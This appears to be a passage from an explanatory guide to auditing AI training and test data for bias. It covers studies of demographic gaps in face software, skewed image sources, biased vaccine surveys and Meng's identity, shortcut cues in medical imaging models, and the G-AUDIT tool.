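| 800 / 200, as in the population | ±2.1 | ±4.2 | ±1.9 |
| 500 / 500 | ±2.6 | ±2.6 | ±2.2 |

Switching from matched to equal numbers reduces precision by 0.3 points for the overall figure and raises it by 1.6 points for group B. That seems a good trade for a test meant to compare groups.

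### Gender Shades

The best-known study of this kind, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested how well commercial software could tell women's faces from men's. Buolamwini and Gebru first checked two existing benchmarks and found that 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in the other had lighter skin. They therefore built a test set with roughly equal groups, using the official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because many of the members were women. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new set and lighter-skinned men 30.3%.

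A dermatologist rated each face on the Fitzpatrick scale, a medical classification of six skin types. The researchers used skin type instead of race because people who identify as Black vary widely in skin colour and racial categories differ between countries. They grouped types I to III as "lighter" and IV to VI as "darker", so that an error of one type would seldom change a face's group. The scale is a rough tool for this purpose, since three of its six types can describe people perceived as white.

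In April and May 2017, they ran three companies' products on the photographs.

| Faces given the wrong gender | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| All women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| All darker-skinned people | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
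| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

(The paper calls these figures one minus the positive predictive value, but the counts only add up if they are the plain share of each group's faces that the software got wrong.)

Someone who checked Microsoft's product separately by gender and by skin type would have seen error rates of 11% for women and 13% for darker-skinned people, but missed the 21% rate for darker-skinned women. The sample was large enough to support that figure. It included about 270 darker-skinned women, which gives a Wilson interval of roughly 16% to 26% for their error rate. The upper end of the interval for lighter-skinned men is about 1%.

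Photographs from the European parliaments were generally sharper, which could have explained the result, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only the South African photographs, which were consistently good. All of Microsoft's mistakes there were on darker-skinned women. Some of these groups are small, though. The perfect score on lighter-skinned women is based on 27 people, so the true error rate could be as high as 12%.

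Buolamwini and Gebru measured the make-up of two benchmarks and the accuracy of three products. None of the companies had disclosed its training data, so the study doesn't prove that unbalanced training data caused the errors, though that explanation is plausible. The study is still often cited as proof, and *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) describes the errors as rooted in unbalanced training data.

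### Face software since 2018

After *Gender Shades* named them, the companies updated their products and substantially reduced the gaps, especially for darker-skinned women, according to a 2019 follow-up by Raji and Buolamwini cited in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*. *Gender Shades* also prompted the US standards institute, NIST, to begin testing for demographic differences in late 2019, according to the Biometric Update article *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

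NIST's tests cover face recognition, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that differences between groups remain in these tests.

In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software that police use to search the Police National Database. It photographed 401 people who had stated their own ethnicity, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs divided almost evenly between six groups by ethnicity and gender. A search counted as a false positive if the person wasn't in the database but the software still returned a face above the matching threshold. With the threshold at 0.8, this happened in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate for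 Black people combines 0.4% for Black men with 9.9% for Black women, so the combination of ethnicity and gender again matters more than either attribute alone.

At a threshold of 0.9, the software produced no false positives for any group, but it found only 87% of the Black people in the database, compared with 91% of white people and 98% of Asian people. The same product can therefore look equal or very unequal depending on which single threshold a report gives. The laboratory also recalculated its results for a mix of people closer to that in real searches, using the weighting described above.

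The version tested dates from 2020, according to Biometric Update, and the maker says that later versions have much less bias. The police were still using the 2020 version. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that the replacement, made by Idemia, has settings with high accuracy and "no significant demographic variation in performance".

That is good news, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the laboratory's criteria count a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, and a small test can miss a large difference. The laboratory itself says that testing fewer than 401 people would have made differences harder to find. A reviewer should ask for the confidence intervals and the number of people in each group, as well as the verdict.

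Testing many subgroups increases the risk of finding a gap that isn't real. If 20 independent comparisons each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. Stricter thresholds for each comparison reduce this risk but make real gaps harder to detect, and the laboratory chose not to use them.

### Where the pictures and words come from

Counting by country works the same way. *No Classification without Representation* (Shankar, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) estimated where the images came from in ImageNet and Open Images, two public collections that researchers used to train many image models. About 45% of the ImageNet sample came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. In Open Images, the American share was 32%, and six countries in North America and Europe supplied 60%. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, and China and India have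 roughly 18% each, so the ratio of image share to population share in ImageNet is around 10 for the United States, 0.06 for China and 0.12 for India. These ratios are rough because the researchers could locate only some of the images (2 million of 9 million in Open Images), and those may not be typical of the rest.

To see whether this mattered, the researchers asked people in Hyderabad to find pictures of bridegrooms from their own communities. Models trained on either collection were much less likely to recognise the bridegrooms in these pictures than in the standard test pictures, and the ImageNet model often labelled them as chain mail. The gap may be larger in practice, because participants found the pictures through web search, which relies partly on image classifiers.

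In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) used photographs from Dollar Street, a project that documents household objects at different incomes. They tested five commercial services and a model trained on public data, using images of 117 kinds of object from 264 homes in 54 countries. Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for those with incomes above $3,500. It was about 15 percentage points higher for American homes than for homes in Somalia or Burkina Faso. In a typical error, several services identified a bar of soap in a Nepali home as food.

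Some of that gap has causes other than missing pictures. Dollar Street sometimes labels an object by its use, so a pot for keeping things cool may be labelled "refrigerator", and a model that answers "pot" is marked wrong. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) relabelled the collection to separate objects from their functions, such as "straw mat" from "used for sleeping". For *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), annotators recorded how about 14,000 of the images differ from typical ones in pose, size, style and other ways, which can help explain the gap in a way that a count by country can't.

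DeVries and colleagues traced part of the problem to language. Most builders of image datasets began with a list of English nouns and searched the web for pictures tagged with them. These searches missed pictures tagged in other languages and things for which English has no word. Even an exact translation can bring back different pictures, because a wedding in India, for example, doesn't look much like one in America. The researchers found such differences when they searched the photo site Flickr for the same words in English and Hindi.

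For text, a reviewer can count documents or words by language and compare the counts with the languages of the expected users. These counts don't show differences among speakers of the same language. Most Spanish speakers live in Latin America, for example, so a Spanish corpus collected only from websites in Spain would leave most of them out. Software that identifies languages also tends to make more mistakes on smaller languages, so it helps to have a speaker of the language read a sample.

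### A dataset built to be counted

*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), built by a team at Sony AI. It has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The people pictured consented, were paid, and reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry. They can withdraw their images at any time and keep the payment.

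Africa supplies 44.7% of the images in Sony AI's FHIBE dataset, compared with 3.0% in COCO, a popular older collection. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people, so its share of the images is about 2.4 times its share of the world's population in FHIBE and 0.16 times in COCO. The *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (2025) calls the dataset "demographically balanced", which clearly doesn't mean that it matches the world's population. Europe supplies 4.4% of FHIBE's images. Low-income countries supply only 0.3%, because most of the African and Asian images come from the next income band up.

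Sony intended its dataset for evaluation, but the groups still become small when attributes are combined. Age group, pronouns, ancestry and skin type together define 1,234 combinations, with a median of 9 images each. If a model makes no mistakes on nine images, its true error rate could still be as high as 30%. When Xiang and colleagues looked for the groups on which models did best and worst, they therefore included only groups with at least ten people and corrected for the number of comparisons.

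Models most often did worst on older people, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry, but this varied by model. One face detector did best on people with the lightest skin type, Asian ancestry and she/her pronouns, while another did best on light-skinned people of African ancestry with the same pronouns. The gaps between groups defined by both skin tone and ancestry were much larger than those between groups defined by only one, so skin tone and ancestry are poor substitutes for each other.

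The detailed labels also helped to explain some gaps in accuracy. Face-matching models were less accurate for people with she/her pronouns, and the researchers traced this to more varied hairstyles. A developer could work on hairstyles directly without collecting more pictures of women. In another case, tests on FHIBE and an older dataset led to opposite conclusions about whether software detects darker-skinned or lighter-skinned people better. For one detector, the difference in FHIBE disappeared among images that showed most of the body. Comparing accuracy between groups can therefore mislead when the groups appear in different kinds of picture.

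The FHIBE team spent nearly $308,500 collecting 28,703 images and about $450,000 more on checking, legal work and a data platform. That comes to roughly $74 for each image it kept, not counting researchers' salaries, which is affordable for a test set but not for a dataset the size of a web corpus. Collecting images with consent also made the pictures tidier, with people closer to the camera and in the middle of the frame. Models did better on many tasks with these images than with web images, so FHIBE may be too easy a test of overall accuracy.

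### When nobody recorded the group

Most datasets don't include each person's group. *Children 'almost invisible' in public imaging datasets*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that a third of the public scan collections in the study of children had no ages. Erdman and colleagues found that 16 collections were repackaged from older ones. Eight of these left out ages that were in their sources, so it is worth checking the original. Buyers of finished products have similar trouble. Walston and colleagues reviewed subgroup reporting for commercial radiology AI, and call its shortcomings a "systemic problem" in a summary from Osaka Metropolitan University (2026).

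Asking people is the best way to get missing group labels, if the team can still reach them. Otherwise someone has to guess. Buolamwini and Gebru judged gender from the politicians' names, titles and photographs. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) used country of birth where it had no record of race, and limited this to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration. Software can guess from faces on a much larger scale, and researchers have used it to label the people in LAION-400M, a dataset of captioned images from the web.

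A person's name gives only a probability that they belong to a group. If 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group B, counting each of them as 0.6 of a member gives about the right total for B, while counting all of them as members overstates it. Inferring group from surname fails for people who took their surname from a spouse or an adoptive family.

Errors in the guesses distort both the count and the test. Suppose software labels the skin images, and gets 80% of B's and 95% of A's right. If b is B's true share, s the software's accuracy on B and t its accuracy on A, then

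observed share of B = b × s + (1 − b) × (1 − t) = 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 8.75%

The representation ratio now looks like 0.44 instead of 0.25. Worse, 475 of the 875 images labelled B are really from A. In the running example the model is right on 60% of B's images and 90% of A's, so its measured accuracy on "B" would be about 76%, and more than half of the gap would vanish. (This assumes that the two kinds of mistake are unrelated.) The count is easy to repair if someone has measured s and t on similar images:

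b = (observed share + t − 1) ÷ (s + t − 1)

The accuracy figure is harder to correct, because the mislabelled images stay mixed in with the rest.

Software that guesses which group people belong to also tends to be least accurate on the groups a reviewer is looking for. IBM's 2017 product would have counted about 490 women in the *Gender Shades* dataset instead of 566. The problem persists in current tools. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested gender classifiers on artificial faces from an older image generator. DeepFace, a widely used free classifier, correctly recognised as women 68.7% of the women generated as "happy" but only 11.3% of those generated as "unhappy".

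*Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) used the same software to count men and women in 8,100 generated pictures of people at work, and found 76.4% men. One author checked 50 pictures by eye and agreed with 48 of the labels, which gives an interval of 87% to 99% for the agreement rate. The paper argues that only an implausibly large, one-sided error could account for the result. One-sided errors do occur, however, and if DeepFace recognised every man but only 68.7% of women, it would label a set that was half women as 66% men. The conclusion probably holds, given the 48 matches, but a few hundred checks, reported separately for women and men, would have supported it much better.

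### The objection to sorting people

Some people object to the sorting itself, even when it is accurate. Software that offers only two genders cannot correctly classify someone who is neither. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) cites a 2019 test in which commercial services did consistently worse on transgender people and could not classify non-binary people. It argues that gender is a matter of self-identification. *Fairness Without Labels* adds that being misgendered by a machine may be more insulting than being misgendered by a person, because people expect machines to be objective. Xiang and colleagues warn that guessing race or gender from pictures can entrench stereotypes. They also note that gathering more pictures of a marginalised group can increase unwanted attention on it.

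These are good reasons not to guess people's groups, and particularly not to attach a guess permanently to someone's record, but they are weaker reasons not to count how many people from each group are in the data. Without group labels of any kind, nobody would have found the error rates for darker-skinned women in 2018 or for Black women in the British police software. Xiang and colleagues list "simply to not check for bias" among the options that developers now have, and it is the easiest of them.

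Much of the harm from collecting group labels is avoidable. FHIBE collected pronouns, which people usually make public anyway, instead of gender identity. It also included optional questions about disability and pregnancy, but published only totals for those answers. A team can also store group labels separately from the training data, subject to the legal rules on holding them.

Measuring a group's share of the data doesn't require a label for everyone. If each of the 10,000 skin images showed a different patient, the health service could pick 400 patients at random and ask them which group they belong to. If 20 said group B, the confidence interval for B's share would be about 3% to 8%, clearly below 20%. If members of B are less willing to answer, their true share will be higher than the estimate, so the service should also report how many people declined. Twenty people are too few to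 measure accuracy on B. To do that, the service would have to recruit more patients from B, with their consent, as they come in.

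## Checking how records were selected

A dataset can contain the right share of every group and still give a false picture of each one. Suppose the health service collects a new set of 10,000 skin images, 8,000 of group A and 2,000 of group B, so that every representation ratio is 1. In both groups, 10% of patients need a referral. Doctors photograph 3 in 10 of those patients, because their skin looks worrying, but only 1 in 10 of the rest. The share of "refer" images is then

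(0.1 × 0.3) ÷ (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 25%

in A and B alike, which is two and a half times the true rate. No count of groups would reveal this. The reviewer has to find out what made some people likelier than others to enter the data.

### Four kinds of selection bias

- Coverage gap: some people had no chance of getting in. Only 40% of Indian adults were active Facebook users in 2021, according to Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, so a survey that recruits through Facebook can't reach the other 60%.
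- Non-response: people receive an invitation and don't answer. In a large American poll in 2024, supporters of Donald Trump were less likely than other voters to take part, according to Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*.
- Self-selection: nobody draws up a list of people to invite, and people put themselves forward. When a company has human graders check its AI system's answers, the graders often see the ones that users complained about, as *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) points out.
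- Convenience sampling: the collector takes whatever is easy to get. Early in the pandemic, one public collection of COVID-19 chest X-rays came from websites and from figures in scientific papers. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, note that such pictures are probably likelier than others to show visible signs of the disease.

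One dataset can have several of these problems, and they need different remedies. Reminders may reduce non-response to a Facebook survey, but they won't reach anyone without an account.

### Matched groups can still be biased

The 2024 Cooperative Election Study, which interviewed 60,000 Americans, is a good test of whether matching groups is enough. For each adult drawn from a census survey, the pollster chose the most similar person from its own pool of respondents, based on gender, race and other characteristics. Chooi compared the resulting sample with the election results in each state. Among respondents whom official records confirmed as voters, the typical error was 12 percentage points for Donald Trump's share and 7 for Kamala Harris's. Trump's supporters were under-represented even among people who were similar on the matched characteristics.

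CVoter's telephone survey in India had the same problem. After its designers gave more weight to under-represented groups, the sample was 52% male, 13% college-educated and 30% urban, compared with 52%, 13% and 31% in the census. The survey still overestimated the share of adults with a first COVID-19 vaccine dose by 14 percentage points on average. People who answered the phone were apparently more likely to be vaccinated than people of the same sex, education and location who didn't answer.

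### Meng's identity

A formula links the strength of selection to the error it causes. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that for any dataset, random or not,

average in the data − average in the population = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

- ρ (rho) is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the data and having a high value. Meng calls it the data defect correlation. It is zero if a person's value has no connection with whether they got in.
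- f is the fraction of the population in the data. The square root is 0 when f is 100%, about 10 when f is 1%, and about 100 when f is 0.01%.
- σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the value, a measure of how much people differ. For a yes-or-no question it is at most 0.5. If everyone had the same value, σ would be 0 and one record would be enough.

The formula is exact because it only rearranges the definition of an average. Let R be 1 for people in the data and 0 for everyone else. The error on the left equals the covariance between R and the value, divided by f. The covariance is their correlation multiplied by their standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f gives √((1 − f)/f).

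Suppose a dataset covers 1% of American voters, which is about 2.3 million people, and 50% of all voters support some candidate. If ρ = 0.005, the error is

0.005 × √(0.99/0.01) × 0.5 ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points. A simple random sample of n people has a typical error of σ/√n, so it would reach the same accuracy with

n ≈ f ÷ ((1 − f) × ρ²) = 0.01 ÷ (0.99 × 0.000025) ≈ 400

If the correlation between being selected and the value being measured is 0.005, then 2.3 million records from 1% of a population estimate the average about as accurately as 400 random records. Meng estimated a correlation of about -0.005 between voting for Trump and responding to a 2016 poll. It was negative because Trump voters were under-represented.

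In this example, a correlation of 0.005 means that 105 of every 10,000 supporters got into the data, compared with 95 of every 10,000 other voters. This difference in response rates is negligible, and no reviewer would notice it by looking at the records.

Random sampling works because it keeps ρ very small, at around 1/√N in a population of N people. Meng compares it to tasting soup. If the cook has stirred well, a spoonful is enough, however large the pot. Without random selection, nothing makes ρ shrink as the population grows, so the error gets larger relative to that of a random sample of the same size. In Chooi's results, the poll's 4,222 respondents in Texas were worth 19 random ones for estimating Trump's share, and its 85 in Vermont were worth 12. Across all the states the range was 12 to 22. The poll had interviewed a roughly similar fraction of voters in every state, and by the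 identity that fraction matters rather than the number of respondents.

Meng derived the identity to decide whether to trust an administrative dataset covering 80% of a population or a survey covering 5%, and the answer depends on the population's size. With ρ = 0.005, records on 80% of a country's 230 million voters are about as informative as 160,000 random ones. A 5% random sample would have 11.5 million, so it is much more accurate if everyone answers. In a town of 100,000 with the same ρ, the administrative records are about as informative as 62,000 random ones, so they are more accurate than the 5% sample, which has only 5,000.

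### The vaccine surveys

ρ is usually unknown, because calculating it requires the true average. COVID-19 vaccination was an exception, since governments counted the doses. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared three American surveys with official counts, and Yang and colleagues did the same for two surveys in India.

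| Survey | Usual number of responses | How it found people | Overestimate of first-dose uptake | Worth how many random responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, US | 250,000 a week | Active Facebook users | 17 points in May 2021 | Under 10 in April 2021 |
| Household Pulse, US | 75,000 a round | Households with a known email address or mobile number | 14 points in May 2021 | Under 750 in May 2021 |
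| Axios–Ipsos, US | 1,000 a round | Online panel recruited by post | 4 points in May 2021 | About 860 (median) |
| Facebook, India | 25,000 a week | Active Facebook users | 37 points on average | About 2 (median) |
| CVoter, India | 2,700 a week | Telephone | 14 points on average | About 9 (median) |

The official counts could be wrong too, so Bradley and colleagues repeated the American calculation assuming those counts were off by 5% in either direction. The Facebook survey's error was then between 14 and 20 points.

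Facebook's estimate was too high partly because its statistical adjustment relied mainly on age and gender. After the adjustment, people with no education beyond high school were 21% of respondents but 39% of American adults, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. But Household Pulse adjusted for education and race, and its estimate was still 14 points too high. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political views and rural residence contributed, since neither of the two big surveys adjusted for them. Axios–Ipsos put more effort into recruitment and lent tablets to panel members without internet access. These members were only 21 of the 995 respondents in one round, but leaving them out would have raised the estimate by half a point.

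Small surveys are not reliably more accurate. Bradley and colleagues looked at three more small or medium-sized surveys, and two missed the official figure. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (2025) compared 34 German surveys with Germany's vaccination rate and found 29 significantly off, 24 of them too high. The median error was 9.8 points. The survey in India also shows that a random starting list doesn't guarantee accuracy when 45% of the people on it don't respond.

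A survey with a lower ρ can still have a larger error. Facebook's survey in India had about half the ρ of its survey in the United States (0.0040 and 0.0079) but more than twice the error. The Indian survey had reached a much smaller fraction of a much larger population.

### Does size make bias worse?

Bradley and colleagues wrote that "small biases are compounded as sample size increases". Statisticians objected to this wording, and with good reason. If the Facebook survey had asked 2,500 people a week in the same way, its estimate would have been just as far off on average. In the example of the voters, raising the response tenfold, from 105 and 95 per 10,000 to 1,050 and 950, leaves the error at exactly 2.5 points. (ρ rises from 0.005 to 0.017, which is one reason not to treat it as a fixed property of a survey.)

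Unjustified confidence grows with sample size. With 100 records, the usual margin of error is about 10 points, so the interval would probably include the true value despite the bias. With 2.3 million records, the margin is 0.06 points, and the true value is about 40 times that far from the estimate. Meng named this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." The bias stays the same size as the sample grows, but it becomes nearly all of the error, and the standard formulas for the margin of error leave it out.

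*Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021), by the Facebook survey's designers, accepts that the survey overestimated vaccination but argues that it was built to detect changes and compare places, and that it did this well. On 27 March 2021, one of the survey's worst days for ranking states by vaccination rate, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank them equally well. By the summer, it would have needed 15,000 to 20,000.

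They also showed that ρ can rise even when response rates stay the same. Imagine two groups of equal size. Group 1 is four times as likely as group 2 to answer the survey and twice as likely to be vaccinated. When 20% of group 1 is vaccinated, the true overall rate is 15% and the survey estimate is 18%. When 80% of group 1 is vaccinated, the true rate is 60% and the estimate is 72%, so the error has grown from 3 percentage points to 12.

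Another objection is that Meng's identity assumes the recorded values are true. If everyone in a random sample told an intimidating interviewer that they were vaccinated, anyone who calculated ρ from the official count would find a large "selection" effect where there was none. Untrue answers may have caused some of the error in the vaccine surveys.

Bradley and colleagues reply that the Facebook survey also got changes wrong, since its error grew throughout the spring. A later study by Yang and colleagues mostly supports the designers. It found that the American survey was worth about 15 random responses for the vaccination rate, about 10,000 for the change from one week to the next, and about 2,000 for the gap between women and men. The last two figures are small fractions of 250,000 but large enough to be useful, so a biased dataset can be good for some purposes even if it is nearly worthless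 for others.

### Selection on features and selection on outcomes

A model usually has to learn how the label depends on the features, rather than estimate an average or a trend. Meng's identity doesn't cover that relationship. Whether selection does harm here depends on what it was based on.

Suppose half of the health service's patients are under 60, and 5% of the younger half and 15% of the older half need a referral. The table compares two ways of choosing whom to photograph. In the first, doctors photograph 1 in 10 younger patients and 5 in 10 older ones, whatever their skin looks like. In the second, as before, they photograph 3 in 10 of the patients who need a referral and 1 in 10 of the rest.

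| | True referral rate | Rate in the data, selected by age | Rate in the data, selected by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 5% | 5% | 14% |
| 60 and over | 15% | 15% | 35% |
| Everyone | 10% | 13% | 25% |

Selecting by age distorts the overall rate but leaves the rate within each age group correct. A model that sees each patient's age can learn the right figures. In general, if selection depends only on the features x, then

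P(label | x, in the data) = P(label | x)

The model must receive the feature, or it will learn 13% for everybody, and the data must contain enough people of every kind. Many methods for correcting surveys, including those in *Debiased machine learning for combining probability and non-probability survey data* (2025), also assume that selection depends only on recorded information, and they fail if it doesn't.

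Selecting records by outcome is worse because it makes the rate wrong for every kind of patient. In this example, the odds of needing a referral are three times too high for all of them. A test on held-out images wouldn't reveal the error, because the same doctors chose those images too.

If the distortion is the same for everyone, the model can still rank patients correctly, and a team that knows the factor of three can undo it. The worst case is a distortion that differs between groups. Suppose doctors pick out worrying cases to photograph in group A but photograph patients in group B at random. A younger patient from A will then seem to have a 14% chance of needing a referral, while an equally ill one from B will seem to have a 5% chance. The model would learn to refer fewer people from B, even though the groups in the dataset are perfectly matched and every label is correct.

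"Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation" simulates a milder version in which 5% of AI answers are graded and those that users rejected are about twice as likely to be chosen for grading. This gave a ρ of 0.029, which by Meng's identity can shift the measured success rate by up to 6 points. The paper concludes that nobody can check for such selection from the labels alone. The problem is more extreme when outcomes exist only for people whom a lender approved or the police arrested.

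### Shortcuts from pooled sources

Teams often build a dataset by joining several smaller ones, which can accidentally link selection to the outcome. If all the sick patients come from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another, anything that differs between the hospitals predicts the label. The letters on an X-ray, the camera or the way patients stand may be much easier for a model to learn than the disease. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut.

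Suppose a cancer clinic supplied 90% of the "refer" skin images and 10% of the others, and a general clinic supplied the rest. A model that recognised only which clinic's camera was used would be right on 90% of held-out images. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the cancer clinic's pictures often include a ruler because doctors use one to track a growing tumour. A patient's phone picture has no ruler, so the model may classify it as healthy.

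This was common in 2020, when many researchers published models that seemed to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. DeGrave and colleagues trained models the way several of those papers had, using 408 positive images from websites and scientific figures and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. The models did very well on held-out images from this pool but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

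To find out what the models had learned, the researchers highlighted the parts of each image that affected the prediction. These often included the small letters that mark a patient's left or right side, which looked different in the two sources. Swapping the letters between a positive and a negative image changed the prediction more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top edge of the picture also made the models more likely to report COVID-19.

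Several explanations and remedies failed. Simpler models lost just as much performance. Counting an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist saw signs of the disease made no difference. Models trained on the Spanish images also did badly elsewhere, although the positive and negative cases came from the same region and research team. Training a model to ignore the source doesn't help when source and label coincide perfectly, because the model would have to ignore the label too.

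A test at another hospital can also miss the problem. For example, the models could identify a patient's sex in both datasets. If more men than women were infected everywhere, a model could score well at a new hospital by identifying men.

Other papers reported similar failures, including *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023), the cues were contrast and sharpness, which affect the whole image, so cropping out the letters would not have removed them. A review cited in *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* found none of the COVID-19 imaging models fit for clinical use. Doctors diagnosed the disease with laboratory tests, and one of the researchers told their University of Washington department, the Allen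 School (2021), that clinical use of the models was "rare or nonexistent".

### A tool for finding shortcuts before training

People found those shortcuts by analysing trained models. G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, looks for shortcuts in the dataset. It gives two scores to every recorded attribute, such as the patient's age, the hospital or the year (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, 2025). G-AUDIT extends *Data AUDIT* (2023), which worked only on images.

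Utility measures how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label. It is the mutual information between the two, with a correction for chance. If half of the images are labelled "refer" and the clinic matches the label 90% of the time, knowing the clinic reduces uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47, so utility is about 0.53.

Detectability measures how well software can recover the attribute from the image. The tool trains a model to predict the attribute and compares its predictions with the true values. If the disease affects the image, the tool trains separate models for sick and healthy patients. Otherwise, a model could predict "cancer clinic" by detecting cancer.

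An attribute is a likely shortcut if both scores are high. The table gives some results for 25,331 images in ISIC 2019, a public skin lesion dataset. The task was to tell malignant lesions from benign ones.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
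| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Height and width probably indicate which camera or clinic an image came from. The researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions beforehand, so the software must have detected other traces. A utility of 0.05 is modest. If both labels were equally common, a two-valued attribute that matched the label 63% of the time would have about that utility.

To see how much harm this could do, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark with the same utility to the training images, then reversed its link with the label in the test images. The model's AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell by about 0.2. This drop is a worst case, because the mark was perfectly visible and such patterns seldom reverse completely in real clinics.

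The tool also works on text and tables. In doctors' notes, the medical department was a more likely shortcut than race or sex for two of three tasks that involved stigmatising language. The models could still be unfair by race or sex, because one department treated only women and about 95% of another's patients were Black. In intensive-care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature.

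G-AUDIT can only test recorded attributes, so it would miss the ruler unless the records mentioned rulers. It also gives high scores to genuine symptoms, so an expert has to decide which attributes are legitimate. The scores have no standard cut-off and aren't easily comparable between datasets. Skin colour scored zero because it didn't predict the label in this collection, but a model trained on few examples of dark skin could still be much less accurate on it.

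### Signs of selection

A reviewer who has no such tool can still look for selection in three ways.

The most direct check is to compare the data with an outside figure, as the vaccine studies did. If the health service's own records show that specialists accept 10% of patients and the dataset has 25% labelled "refer", the selection of cases favoured referrals. The team must not have already used the outside figure to build or adjust the dataset. Chooi therefore ignored the poll's final weights, which the pollster had calculated from the election result. A mismatch on any one variable is enough to show that the data is not a random sample, but a match doesn't rule out selection bias in other variables.

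Missing values are another sign of biased selection, so the reviewer should count them separately for each source, group and label. If 30% of "refer" images and 5% of the others have no recorded age, then whether age was recorded is related to the label. Perhaps the urgent cases came from a clinic with a different form. Deleting the incomplete records would then remove a much larger share of the "refer" images than of the others.

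The last check is to train a classifier to tell the sources apart. The reviewer takes, say, 500 "do not refer" images from each of two clinics, trains on 800 of them and tests on the other 200. Using a single label keeps the classifier from relying on the disease. Guessing would give an accuracy between about 43% and 57%. An accuracy of 90% means the images carry traces of their clinic, and the reviewer should then compare the share of "refer" labels at each. The referral model will probably use the traces as a shortcut if that share is 60% at one clinic and 5% at the other, but they are of little use to it if the share is 10% at both.

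The same method can compare the whole dataset with a few hundred pictures of the service's current patients. If the classifier can't distinguish the two sets, that is reassuring about the images, but it doesn't rule out selection by outcome, because the classifier isn't given the labels. A cruder test is to black out the lesion in every picture and retrain the model. Some accuracy is legitimate, since sun-damaged skin around a mole is a real warning sign. But if accuracy hardly falls, the original model has probably been relying on the ruler, the lighting or the camera.

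## Checking what the labels measure and who assigned them

All of these tests for shortcuts assume that the labels are right, but a label may be a poor measure of what the team wants to know. A reviewer can ask three questions about any label:

- What does it stand in for? The skin images say "refer" if a doctor referred the patient, but the health service wants to know who needs a specialist.
- For whom did someone record it? If the service used biopsy results instead, only patients whom a doctor had sent for a biopsy would have a label.
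- Who decided it? It could be a dermatologist, a family doctor in a hurry, an online worker or another model.

### Health costs as a proxy for illness

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so the hospitals use software to find the patients who will need the most care. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used tools. They had access to its inputs, label and scores, as well as the patients' later medical records, which outsiders rarely get in combination.

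The study covered 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The tool used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically put forward for the programme everyone who scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

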